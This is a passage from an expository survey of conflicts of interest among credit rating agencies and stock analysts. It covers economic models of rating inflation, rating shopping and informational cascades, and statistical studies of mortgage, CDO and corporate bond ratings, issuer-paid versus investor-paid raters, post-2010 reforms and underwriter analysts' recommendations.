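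Skilled analysts also become more expensive, because banks want them too. Former agency employees said that during the mortgage boom, banks such as Goldman Sachs were offering million-dollar pay packages to rating analysts who had earned far less. In an internal email in October 2006, an S&P employee complained of a "severe understaffing situation" but noted that revenue had not suffered. All four changes push the agency towards spending less on accuracy.

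This result depends on what the agency expects to happen next. In the main version of the model, today's conditions don't help predict tomorrow's, so a high fee makes it more tempting to give a good rating today without making future business more valuable. If fees rose permanently, both the temptation and the value of future business would increase, and accuracy could rise or fall. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro also let booms and slumps persist. The longer the agency expects booms to last, the more it spends on accuracy, in both booms and slumps.

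In this model, an agency is most careless when it expects the boom to end soon. An agency that believed the boom was permanent would have good reason to protect its reputation. The model therefore explains cynical raters better than enthusiastic ones, although low default rates and expensive analysts could lead either kind to do worse work.

Most of the result still holds when the model includes a second agency. If one agency loses its reputation, the other gains a monopoly. This is most likely to happen in a slump, when bad ratings come to light, so both agencies have another reason to be more careful in slumps than in booms.

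### Building a reputation, then spending it

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the Raters*, examine whether concern for its reputation is enough to keep a rating agency honest when it has no competitors. Investors in their model cannot tell whether the agency is always honest or honest only while honesty is profitable. Each good rating that turns out well makes investors trust the agency more. This raises the price it can charge for the next good rating, which increases the temptation to sell an undeserved one. The agency may therefore rate accurately until investors trust it and then collect fees for inflated ratings.

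Mathis and colleagues found that concern for reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if enough of its income comes from work other than rating complex products. That mix of income can change quickly. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006 as structured finance grew. Mathis and colleagues proposed that a central platform, rather than the issuer, should choose and pay the rater.

Bolton and colleagues show why timing matters with a two-period version of the model. In the second period, the agency has no future profits to protect, so it inflates its ratings. In the first, it stays honest only if later profits count for enough. If the agency's private assessment is right 90% of the time and bad products default 10% of the time, later profits must count for about 11 times as much as today's. With a 2% default rate, they must count for about 56 times as much. An agency can expect years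 of fees at the start of a boom but has less to lose near the end, so its standards should fall as the boom goes on.

### Rating shopping

Ratings can also be too high even when every rater is honest and competent. An issuer can ask several agencies for an opinion and publish only the most favourable, which is called rating shopping. In 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* quoted a president of Moody's acknowledging that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on."

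Suppose three honest raters assess the same bond, and their errors are independent and normally distributed around zero. The highest of the three ratings will be too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, where the standard deviation measures the typical size of a rater's error. The average overstatement is about 0.56 standard deviations with two raters and about 1.16 with five.

Complexity makes the errors larger. If the standard deviation of the errors is half a notch on the rating scale, as it might be for a simple bond, choosing the highest of three ratings adds only about 0.4 of a notch on average. If it is two notches, the same choice adds about 1.7. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, use this to explain why ratings became inflated only in the 2000s, even though issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. They argue that the products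 had become complex enough for honest raters to disagree.

Shopping misleads readers only if they overlook the missing ratings. An investor who knew that the issuer had asked three agencies could allow for it. The size of the effect also depends on how much the raters' errors differ. If their errors had a correlation of 0.75, perhaps because they used similar models, the overstatement would fall by half, to about 0.42 standard deviations. But that would hardly be an improvement, because the raters would tend to be wrong together.

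### Trusting investors and competition

Bolton and colleagues model both ratings shopping and deliberate rating inflation, with two groups of investors. Sophisticated investors understand why an agency might inflate a rating and discount it, while trusting investors take it at face value. Such trust can be reasonable for a pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on the fund's returns, or whose rules allow anything with a high enough rating, because the manager has little reason to investigate further.

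When more investors trust ratings, an issuer can earn more from a good rating and will pay the agency more for one. Bolton and colleagues expect the number of trusting investors to grow in a boom, when most investments are sound and checking them seems less worthwhile.

If rating agencies are honest and enough investors are trusting, investors and issuers as a group do better with one agency than with two. Two opinions contain more information than one, but an issuer with one good report and one bad report can publish the good one and withhold the other. Two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings, so this isn't a general case for monopoly. Requiring issuers to buy ratings from both agencies would be better still, since neither agency would then need to please issuers.

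The model also shows why changing how agencies charge may not be enough. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, persuaded the three large agencies to charge for their initial analysis of some structured products whether or not the issuer used the rating. In the model, paying agencies in advance removes their reward for inflating ratings, but an issuer can still hide a bad result unless it must disclose every rating it obtains. An agency paid in advance also has less reason to work hard on the rating, so Bolton and colleagues would add outside oversight of its methods.

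### Copying other raters

Raters may also agree too much without anyone paying them to. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how sensible people can copy one another's mistakes. The theory is general but easy to apply to ratings.

In a simple model, several raters take turns calling a company sound or unsound. Before any research, both are equally likely. Each rater's own research is right two times out of three. Raters can see earlier verdicts but not the research behind them. The first rater reports what it found. If the second agrees, the third should agree too, even if its own research points the other way, because the first two findings outweigh its own. Every later rater is in the same position, so later verdicts add no information. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and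 the process starts again with the third.

Under these assumptions, the group settles on the wrong answer 20% of the time. Fifteen raters working separately and taking a majority vote would be wrong only about 9% of the time. Fifteen matching verdicts can reflect the work of just two raters, much as one analyst's "buy" on Enron was based on the rating agencies' confidence.

Shared optimism makes copying worse. Suppose everyone initially believes there is an 80% chance that the company is sound. One unfavourable finding of the same quality lowers that only to about 67%, so even the first rater will call the company sound whatever its research finds, and nobody's research affects the published verdicts.

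Later raters copy earlier ones because they see the verdicts but not the evidence behind them. If each rater also published its findings, later raters could combine them. The theory also implies that, because such a consensus rests on so little research, one convincing piece of public news can reverse it, even after many identical verdicts.

### Ratings that are too harsh in slumps

Bar-Isaac and Shapiro expect ratings to become more accurate in a slump, but Chen, Gu and Yao (2013) argue in *Rating Inflation versus Deflation* that ratings may become too harsh. Their model differs in that trusting investors abandon any agency whose well-rated product defaults, even if the rating was an honest mistake. Sophisticated investors can find out afterwards whether the agency lied.

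A bad rating costs the agency its fee but protects its reputation, because the product never reaches the market and so cannot default. This protection is worth more in a slump, when defaults are more common.

In the simplest case, every investor is trusting and economic conditions persist. The table shows the agency's choices if its private assessment is right 80% of the time. These choices depend on how many times more the agency values future profits than today's.

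| | Boom: 2% of bad products default | Slump: 10% of bad products default |
|---|---|---|
| Too generous | Less than 62.5 times | Less than 12.5 times |
| Honest | 62.5 to 250 times | 12.5 to 50 times |
| Too harsh | More than 250 times | More than 50 times |

An agency that values the future at 20 times the present would be too generous in the boom but honest in the slump. One that values it at 55 times the present would also be too generous in the boom, but too harsh in the slump. Caring more about reputation therefore does not always make ratings more accurate.

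If all investors were sophisticated, nobody would punish honest mistakes and the agency would never be too harsh. Chen and colleagues prove their result for cases where the share of trusting investors exceeds a minimum, which is about 98% with the slump numbers above and is never below two-thirds. Such a high share seems unlikely in a market full of professional investors. A weaker version of the idea may still hold, because courts, politicians and newspapers can also punish a rater for a default without asking whether the rating was reasonable. Chen and colleagues warn that making agencies liable for bad ratings could reduce rating inflation in booms but increase harshness in slumps.

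### How data could tell the models apart

Most of these models predict generous ratings in a boom, so finding generous ratings does not show which model is right. The models differ in which ratings they predict will be worst, and when.

| Model | What the result depends on | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt: new products | Failure in a new market does little harm to a rater's older business | Raters turn down new products that they do not understand, for fear of losing existing clients |
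| Bar-Isaac and Shapiro: spending on accuracy | Investors learn about quality only from defaults, and the boom is not expected to last | Ratings from years with high fees and few defaults are as accurate as ratings from slumps |
| Mathis and colleagues: spending a reputation | Investors cannot tell an honest rater from an opportunist | Accuracy holds up as a trusted rater earns more of its income from complex products |
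| Skreta and Veldkamp: shopping | Raters make different errors, and readers ignore unpublished ratings | Complex products with one published rating do as well as those with the same grade from three agencies |
| Bolton and colleagues: trust and competition | Many investors take ratings at face value | Ratings are no more generous where investors rely on them heavily, or where issuers have more agencies to choose from |
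| Bikhchandani and colleagues: copying | Raters see one another's verdicts but not the evidence | Raters agree no more often when they can see earlier verdicts |
| Chen and colleagues: harsh slumps | Investors punish a rater for any default, including honest mistakes | Companies that agencies downgrade in slumps default as often as their new grades imply |

Counting defaults could give the wrong answer, as it would have in 2007. Suppose an agency assesses 1,000 products in a slump, of which 300 are bad. It catches 90% of the bad ones and gives the other 30 a good rating, along with the 700 good products. If 20% of those 30 default, there are 6 defaults among the 730 well-rated products, or 0.8%.

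In a boom, only 100 of the 1,000 products are bad, but the agency catches just half of them. If 4% of the 50 it misses default, there are 2 defaults among the 950 well-rated products, or 0.2%. The agency's record looks four times better even though its work has become much worse. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro find that the default rate among well-rated products can rise or fall when a boom reduces both the number of bad products and their chance of default. A fair test has to compare ratings of similar products that later faced the same economic conditions.

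## Statistical studies of credit ratings

Mortgage securities issued before the 2008 crisis nearly allow such a test. Banks issued thousands of similar deals within a few years, and detailed records of the underlying loans survive, so researchers can ask how an agency should have rated a deal given what it knew at the time. For ordinary company bonds, researchers have mostly compared agencies that rated the same companies but earned their money differently.

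### How risky loans became AAA bonds

A mortgage-backed security pays investors from a pool of home loans. The issuer divides the claims on the pool into ranked layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first and reach the highest only after wiping out all those below it. The top tranche can therefore be much safer than the average loan in the pool.

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) gives an example with two bonds. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. The issuer pools them and sells two $1 tranches. The junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the defaults are unrelated, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of failing (10% of 10%).

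The table extends the example to other correlations. At 0 the defaults are unrelated, and at 1 the two bonds always default or survive together.

| Correlation between defaults | Chance that the senior tranche fails | Chance that the junior tranche fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The pool's expected loss is the same in every row. An agency could estimate each bond's risk perfectly and still misjudge the senior tranche's risk by a factor of ten. The agencies had little practice at estimating correlation because they had rated companies one at a time.

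Banks then repeated the process with collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), similar structures that can hold many kinds of debt. Many CDOs held the lower tranches of mortgage securities. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds rated just below investment grade, assuming that each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, with a correlation of 0.2 inside each pool. The middle tranche of a pool, which absorbed losses between 6% and 12%, qualified for BBB-, the lowest investment grade. When they combined the 40 middle tranches and divided the result again, all of it except the portion absorbing the first 6% of losses qualified for AAA.

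Those new AAA ratings were fragile. The new middle tranche dropped from AAA to the B range, well below investment grade, if the correlation was 0.4 instead of 0.2. It lost half its expected value if the default risk was 10% instead of 5%. The senior tranches of the original pools fell only to the A range in either case.

Home loans tend to default together, because a fall in house prices hurts many borrowers at once. Large-scale subprime lending, to borrowers with poor credit records, was also recent, so the agencies had few past defaults to learn from. Even so, structured finance brought in 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006, compared with 32% from company bonds.

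### An agency's departures from its own model

An honest agency could have chosen the wrong correlation. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined instead whether an agency followed its own model. They used data from one of the three large agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's model would support at AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA.

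The agency usually rated a larger share of a CDO AAA than its model supported. In an earlier draft, Griffin and Tang (2009) reported that 84% of the adjustments were upward and that the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share, raising it from about 63% to about 75%. The largest increases were in the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, where the model supported 42.6% and the agency added 26.8 points. In the top fifth, the agency added almost nothing. CDOs with very different risks therefore ended up with similar AAA shares.

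The agencies had always said that ratings involve judgment as well as modelling. An experienced manager or outside insurance, for example, could make a CDO safer in ways the model left out. But Griffin and Tang found that such features explained little of the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more severe downgrades later, which would be surprising if the agency's analysts had spotted real strengths that the model left out. For company ratings, however, Moody's own study had suggested that analysts' judgment helped.

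Griffin and Tang also checked whether the agency applied its published standard for AAA. Such standards set a very low maximum probability that losses will reach the tranche, such as Fitch's 0.08% over seven years. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs in the sample met only the agency's standard for AA. This shortfall alone added only 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA share. Combined with the adjustments, however, it left the average AAA tranche with only as much protection as the agency's rules required for BBB.

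The study covers only one agency and cannot show why its analysts made the adjustments. Later downgrades are also an imperfect measure of quality, since agencies decide when to make them. Still, the study provides unusually direct evidence of rating inflation, because it compares the ratings with the agency's own model and standards and does not rely on knowing that house prices were about to fall.

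### Ratings through the mortgage boom

*MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) examined whether the rating agencies' standards changed over time. Its sample was 3,144 mortgage deals from 2001 to 2007, which were backed by 12.1 million loans and covered nearly 90% of the market studied. The deals held either subprime loans or "Alt-A" loans, whose borrowers had better credit records but often gave little proof of income.

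Ashcraft and colleagues measured how strict ratings were by the share of each deal ranked below the AAA tranches. This cushion absorbs losses before they reach AAA investors. If $850 million of a $1 billion deal is AAA, the cushion is 15%. Riskier loans should have a larger cushion.

To estimate risk without hindsight, they built a simple default model from facts such as borrowers' credit scores and recent house prices. They re-estimated it for every six months of deals, using only data from before those deals. Then they calculated how the cushions had changed for loans of equal risk.

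The agencies became stricter from 2001 until the end of 2004. Between early 2005 and mid-2007, when banks were issuing the most deals, the risk-adjusted cushion shrank by 13 percentage points for subprime deals and 3 points for Alt-A. The average cushions over the whole period were 17.6% and 6.9%. The decline was not visible in the raw figures, because the actual cushions stayed about the same while the loans became riskier.

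About half of the decline reflects slowing house prices. An agency that deliberately looked past short-term price movements might defend that part as rating through the cycle. That defence doesn't apply to the rest, which came mainly from riskier loans. Frank Raiter, who had run S&P's mortgage ratings, later testified that S&P repeatedly delayed an updated model based on more loans and never fully adopted it. He believed the new model would have required much larger cushions against losses for the riskiest deals.

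The ratings still contained information, since deals with larger cushions generally had more defaults. But deals with many poorly documented loans did worse than their ratings implied, even compared with other risky deals. This was true both of deals made before the boom's peak and of those caught in the crash. This pattern fits the theory that ratings are most inflated for the products that are hardest to assess.

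The timing also fits models in which high fees tempt agencies to lower their standards. Ashcraft and colleagues were cautious about this explanation because those models do not easily explain why the agencies became stricter before 2005. The agencies may have reacted late to past defaults. Loans from 2001 and 2002 had gone bad quickly, while those from 2003 to 2005 did well at first.

Other studies suggest that commercial pressure played some part. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) compared bonds from large issuers, which brought the agencies more business, with similar bonds from small ones. In the boom years of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher yields on the large issuers' bonds, and those bonds later fell further in price. Investors therefore seem to have suspected that agencies favoured their biggest clients, but to have underestimated how much. *Credit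 Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011) found preliminary evidence that prices followed ratings more closely than the ratings' ability to predict defaults justified.

The evidence for rating shopping is weaker. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that agencies were more likely to downgrade CDO tranches that only one agency had rated, as one would expect if some issuers had hidden worse opinions from other agencies. Ashcraft and colleagues saw the same pattern in subprime deals, but more than 99% of the deals in their sample had at least two raters for the senior tranches, so this kind of shopping cannot explain most of the failure there.

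### How badly the AAA mortgage bonds performed

NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* (2018) summarises work by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, who followed mortgage bonds from 8,615 deals until the end of 2013. About 75% of the AAA bonds had practically no losses. AAA subprime bonds lost an average of 0.42% of their principal, less than other AAA mortgage bonds. Ospina and Uhlig found much more ratings inflation among bonds rated A or below, which made up a small part of the market.

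These figures show that AAA mortgage bonds weren't worthless, but the agencies may still have rated them badly. Ospina and Uhlig studied the original mortgage bonds, whereas Griffin and Tang studied CDOs, in which errors multiply. A small loss can also be large by AAA standards. Fitch estimated that 0.19% of AAA company bonds would default within ten years. If investors recovered half their money on those bonds, they would lose about 0.1% overall, less than a quarter of the subprime figure. AAA mortgage bonds of all kinds issued between 2006 and 2008 lost about 2.3%, despite enormous government support for banks and the housing market.

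### When S&P began charging issuers

Mortgage ratings are poor evidence of the effect of issuers' fees, because issuers paid for nearly all of them. Company bonds in the 1970s offer a better test. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but S&P continued to charge investors until July 1974. During those four years both agencies often rated the same bond, so researchers can compare their ratings.

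Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose until the difference disappeared. Changes in the economy cannot easily explain this, since they would have affected both agencies' ratings of the same bond.

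The rise was modest, averaging about a fifth of a rating category and lowering the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, according to Jiang and colleagues' 2011 summary. The rise occurred only where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, either because the bond was likely to bring a higher fee or because the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

But higher ratings are not necessarily worse, and Moody's ratings were not a neutral standard. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) studied the same changes and found that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to investor-paid ones. More optimistic issuer-paid ratings also predicted higher profits. Bonsall attributes this to companies sharing more private information with a rater when they have a contract with it.

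Better information could have improved the order of the ratings while fees pushed up their level. It is hard to explain why the increase was concentrated among the most valuable clients by information alone. But risky companies are also the ones about which private information may be most useful.

In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that issuers inflate ratings by shopping for high ones, but argues that ratings would not become more accurate just because issuers stopped paying for them. An agency could still misjudge a new product, for example, or keep a rating high to avoid admitting an earlier mistake.

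### Raters paid by investors

Egan-Jones, a small American agency, built its reputation by selling ratings to investors. It cut Enron to junk several weeks before the three large agencies did. One success proves little, but *Differential Properties in the Ratings of Certified versus Non-Certified Bond-Rating Agencies* (Beaver, Shakespeare and Soliman, 2006) compared its ratings systematically with those of Moody's and found that Egan-Jones responded to new information sooner.

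Moody's and Egan-Jones differed in more than how they were paid. Regulators and parties to private contracts relied on Moody's ratings, while Egan-Jones did not yet have official recognition. Beaver and colleagues argued that this reliance gave Moody's reason to be more cautious. Some of the advantage credited to investor payment may therefore exist because less depended on Egan-Jones's ratings.

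Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, a subscriber-paid firm that computes its grades from companies' accounts. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to identify default risk, even after an adjustment for Moody's preference for stability. Rapid Ratings also ranked companies by risk more accurately. By contrast, when Moody's compared its ratings with its own price-based model, slowing the model's grades removed their advantage. A formula based on accounts may be harder to outperform than one based on volatile share prices.

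Faster warnings have a drawback if they bring more false alarms. The made-up example below compares a slow rater with a fast one, assuming that 20 of 1,000 companies default and that each timely warning saves investors $60.

| | Slow rater | Fast rater |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about companies that default | 12 | 16 |
| False alarms | 40 | 100 |
| Net benefit if each false alarm costs $2 | $640 | $760 |
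| Net benefit if each false alarm costs $10 | $320 | –$40 |

An investor who can cheaply sell a bond and buy it back would prefer a rater that changes its ratings quickly, but a slower rater is better where a downgrade forces funds to sell or sets off a rating trigger. The comparison between Moody's and Rapid Ratings therefore doesn't show which kind of rating regulators should use.

An investor-paid rater may also improve other agencies' ratings. Xia (2014), in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, compared S&P's ratings before and after Egan-Jones began covering each company. Afterward, S&P's ratings tracked the company's credit risk more closely, and investors learned more from its rating changes. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so the comparison is not a true experiment. But the result makes sense if a rival with no reason to please the issuer makes S&P's mistakes easier to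 see.

Bond investors appear to use issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings together. Badoer, Demiroglu and James found in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that investors charge a company more to borrow when its issuer-paid rating is higher than its investor-paid one. Investors can compare the two more easily for company bonds than they could for mortgage securities, for which few investor-paid ratings existed.

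### Conflicts among investor-paid raters

Investors who pay for ratings may not want accurate ones, because they gain from a high rating on a bond they own and from a low rating on one they have bet against. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants acting as rating analysts gave a company a higher rating when an important client owned its securities and a lower one when the client was betting against them. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated, presumably because participants expected more scrutiny.

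Regulation creates another conflict, because an insurer may want a high-yielding bond whose rating makes it count as safe. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields, as it would if it were catering to such clients. But these bonds may have been underpriced, so the pattern alone does not prove that Egan-Jones inflated its ratings.

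In January 2013 the SEC barred Egan-Jones for 18 months from rating asset-backed and government securities as an officially recognised agency. According to the SEC, Egan-Jones had overstated its experience with those securities when it applied for recognition, and had broken rules on conflicts of interest. In 2022 the agency and its founder, Sean Egan, agreed to pay about $2 million in penalties. The SEC said that Egan had helped decide a client's rating while involved in winning business from that client. By then Egan-Jones was charging some issuers for ratings, so it was no longer a clear example of an agency paid by investors. The 2013 case shows that a rater with a good forecasting record can still misrepresent its qualifications.

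### When Fitch gained ground

People who call for more competition among rating agencies assume that the agencies will compete on accuracy. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, tested this assumption using the growth of Fitch, which became a serious rival to Moody's and S&P around 2000, largely by merging with smaller agencies. Fitch's market share grew faster in some industries than in others, so they compared how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed as Fitch's share changed.

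Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch grew, and their ratings became less closely related to bond yields and worse at predicting default. The weaker links to yields and defaults suggest that the companies had not simply become safer. Together, the findings support the view that an issuer with more agencies to choose from has more power over each of them.

However, Fitch did not enter industries at random. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, argued that unobserved differences between industries could explain both Fitch's share and the level of ratings. When they controlled for these differences, they found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. The case against competition among issuer-paid agencies is therefore plausible but unsettled. Xia's result suggests that the effect of competition may also depend on whether the new rival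 needs the issuer's business.

### Do company ratings rise in booms?

The mortgage studies found lax standards in the part of the market that was booming. Evidence on ordinary companies is weaker. Amato and Furfine compared companies with similar size, debt, profits and share-price risk, and found a boom bias only in new and recently changed ratings. Their full sample had 10,144 yearly observations of S&P's ratings, and the sample of new and changed ratings had 2,353.

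To gauge the effect of this bias, they calculated how ratings would change if the economy moved from an upturn to a downturn while each company's finances stayed the same. Using the gap between actual and sustainable growth to measure the cycle, they predicted that 26% of the new and changed ratings would differ, usually by one full letter category. Of 836 companies that would be rated BBB in an upturn, 174 would fall to junk in a downturn. The 26% estimate is sensitive to the measure of the cycle, and two alternatives gave 12% and 56%.

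Amato and Furfine also found a slow trend in the opposite direction. Over the two decades to 2001, S&P gave harsher grades to companies whose finances had not changed. At the estimated rate, a typical AA company would have become an A company after about seven and a half years. Economists still disagree about whether standards really tightened, and Krystyniak and Staneva dispute this in their 2024 paper, *The Myth of Tightening Credit Rating Standards in the Market for Corporate Debt*. If standards did tighten, the trend could partly hide a boom bias from anyone who simply compared average ratings in different years.

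Viegas de Carvalho, Laux and Pereira (2014), in *The stability and accuracy of credit ratings*, tested accuracy directly with ratings of American non-financial companies from 1994 to 2011. They found some evidence that Moody's and S&P ranked companies by risk most accurately towards the end of recessions, as models in which agencies work less carefully in booms would predict. But their measure, the accuracy ratio, depends only on the order of the ratings, so it can't show whether ratings were too high or too low overall.

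Viegas de Carvalho and colleagues also found that the agencies changed ratings most in bad times, mainly by downgrading, and that ratings were not more accurate in periods with more changes. Changes became more frequent shortly before companies issued more bonds. The researchers suggest that agencies time their reviews partly to show future clients and investors that they are paying attention.

Company ratings may even have improved while mortgage ratings deteriorated. In *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in Credit Rating Properties*, Cheng and Neamtiu (2009) found that the agencies' ratings of company bonds became more accurate and timely after Enron's collapse embarrassed the agencies and brought political pressure. By 2005, the same agencies were loosening their standards for mortgage securities. An agency's record in one market is therefore poor evidence about its ratings in another,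 especially when the second market is new and growing quickly.

### After the reforms of 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies and created an SEC office to inspect them every year. It required agencies to strengthen their internal controls and federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. It also ended the exemption from Regulation FD that senators had criticised after Enron. But issuers continued to choose and pay their raters. The Senate had voted for a board to assign agencies to structured products. The final law required a study instead, and the SEC never set up the board.

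Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found no sign that company ratings became more accurate after the act. The agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings (junk ratings for companies that did not default within a year). Investors also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that the downgrades were less informative. The changes were larger in industries where Fitch had a small share and Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect.

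This looks like the excessive harshness that some economic models predict when raters fear punishment for any default. But few companies defaulted during the recovery after 2010, which would have made even reasonable caution look excessive. Dimitrov and colleagues allowed for economic conditions and companies' finances, but they had only a couple of years of data from after the law. Their study also cannot show how the agencies would behave in the next boom.

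More recent work on company ratings is more encouraging. Bonsall, Koharki and colleagues (2023), in *Do Rating Agencies Behave Defensively for Higher Risk Issuers?*, found that analysts' adjustments for qualitative factors become more accurate as a company's risk of default rises. They attribute this to the agencies' concern for their reputation, which suffers most when a company defaults. Griffin and Tang found the opposite for CDOs. However, companies early in a boom often still look low-risk, so their ratings may not benefit from this added accuracy.

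In 2011 S&P withdrew its preliminary ratings of a large commercial mortgage deal shortly before the sale was due to close, and issuers stopped hiring it for much of that market. S&P had lost its standing with issuers rather than investors, and it needed to win issuers back because they pay for ratings. *Reputations and Credit Ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020) found that S&P then relaxed its standards relative to other agencies and recovered some of the lost business. In 2015 the SEC barred S&P for a year from rating one common type of commercial mortgage-backed security, after accusing it of misleading investors about its methods.

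## Statistical studies of stock analysts

Researchers can judge a stock analyst much sooner than a credit rating agency. Few companies default, and those that do usually take years, but a share has a new price every trading day. Each recommendation has a date, so researchers can compare how shares performed after different kinds of analysts recommended them. Several studies use such comparisons to test whether analysts give worse advice about a company when their employer earns fees from it, a conflict much like the one between rating agencies and issuers.

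### Why a bank's other business affects its research

An investment bank helps a company sell shares to the public, a service called underwriting. It examines the company, sets a price and finds buyers. The same bank also trades shares for investors, and its analysts advise them on what to buy. The company wants a high price for its shares, while investors want to know if the price is too high.

Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, describe two main influences on an analyst's pay in the 1990s. The first was reputation among investors, measured mainly by *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual poll of more than 750 money managers and institutions. The second was the revenue the analyst brought in, which was easiest to measure for underwriting. Analysts who helped win underwriting business could earn bonuses two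 to four times those of analysts who did not.

Analysts could help banks win underwriting business because companies wanted favourable coverage after they sold their shares. In surveys of executives whose companies had gone public, about 75% said the research department and its analyst's reputation were key factors in choosing a lead underwriter. Banks also had reason to keep these clients happy afterwards. A Morgan Stanley memo quoted in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1992 proposed a policy "that we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

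But an underwriter also learns a lot about a company while preparing to sell its shares. The underwriter's analysts might therefore give better advice than outsiders, just as private information may have improved issuer-paid credit ratings.

### Recommendations from a company's own underwriter

Michaely and Womack tested these two possibilities on 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. In the companies' first year, lead underwriters issued 112 new buy recommendations and other brokers issued 102. Underwriters had to wait 25 days after the share sale before giving an opinion. In the first two months, they issued 75 buys, compared with 50 from all other brokers. Only three of the analysts' 360 recommendations of all kinds were sells, and none of those came from an underwriter.

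The table shows average returns compared with those of other companies of similar size.

| Period | Underwriter's analyst said "buy" | Another broker's analyst said "buy" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before | –1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Next three months | +3.6% | +12.5% |
| Next twelve months | –5.3% | +13.1% |

After a year, the underwriters' picks were 18 percentage points behind. If underwriters had better information, it did not help the investors who followed their advice. Underwriters also tended to recommend shares that had been falling, which is when a client would most want support. Share prices rose less after an underwriter's recommendation, so investors may have been suspicious of the advice, but they apparently still gave it too much weight.

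Poor analyst skill does not easily explain the result, because at 12 of the 14 largest underwriters, buy recommendations on other banks' clients did better than those on the bank's own clients.

Michaely and Womack also report a much larger gap over two years. Companies recommended only by their own underwriter fell 18% behind similar companies, while those recommended only by other brokers finished 45% ahead. These figures are less useful because they start from the original offering price, so they include gains from before the recommendations. It was also impossible to sort the companies into these groups until the first year was over. The one-year comparison in the table avoids both problems, but it covers only two years of new companies.

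### Which analysts got better jobs

A bank can get optimistic research by hiring and promoting optimists, without telling its analysts to be optimistic. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) looked for this in the careers of 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on pay, so they tracked moves into and out of the ten most prestigious firms, where analysts usually earned much more.

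Analysts with at least three years' experience received two scores for their earnings forecasts. The accuracy score measured how close an analyst's forecasts were to the actual figures, compared with those of other analysts covering the same companies. The optimism score was the share of an analyst's forecasts that were above the other analysts' average.

Accuracy affected analysts' careers. The least accurate tenth were about 62% more likely to drop out of the top firms and about 52% less likely to move up into them. But among analysts of similar accuracy, Hong and Kubik found that the most optimistic tenth were about 90% more likely to move up. In a typical year only 2.7% of analysts at lesser firms moved up, so optimism raised the chance to about 5%. Unusually pessimistic analysts were not clearly penalized.

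During the boom of 1996 to 2000, firms became more tolerant of bad forecasts. Being in the least accurate tenth raised an analyst's yearly chance of dropping out of the top firms by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points before the boom. Optimism seemed to become more valuable, but that change could have been due to chance. Accuracy also mattered less, and optimism more, for analysts who covered more of their own firm's underwriting clients.

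Hong and Kubik mention a well-known example at the bank Merrill Lynch. Jonathan Cohen used valuation models and could not accept the forecasts of internet companies' managers. He left, and Merrill hired Henry Blodget, who was more willing to accept such forecasts.

The study measures careers and earnings forecasts, so it cannot show whether investors lost money. Hong and Kubik also acknowledge that it may take skill to write an optimistic report that investors believe. Even so, their results suggest that research can become more optimistic in a boom without any analyst changing their mind, if firms keep giving the best jobs to the analysts who are already the most optimistic.

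### Before and after the peak of 2000

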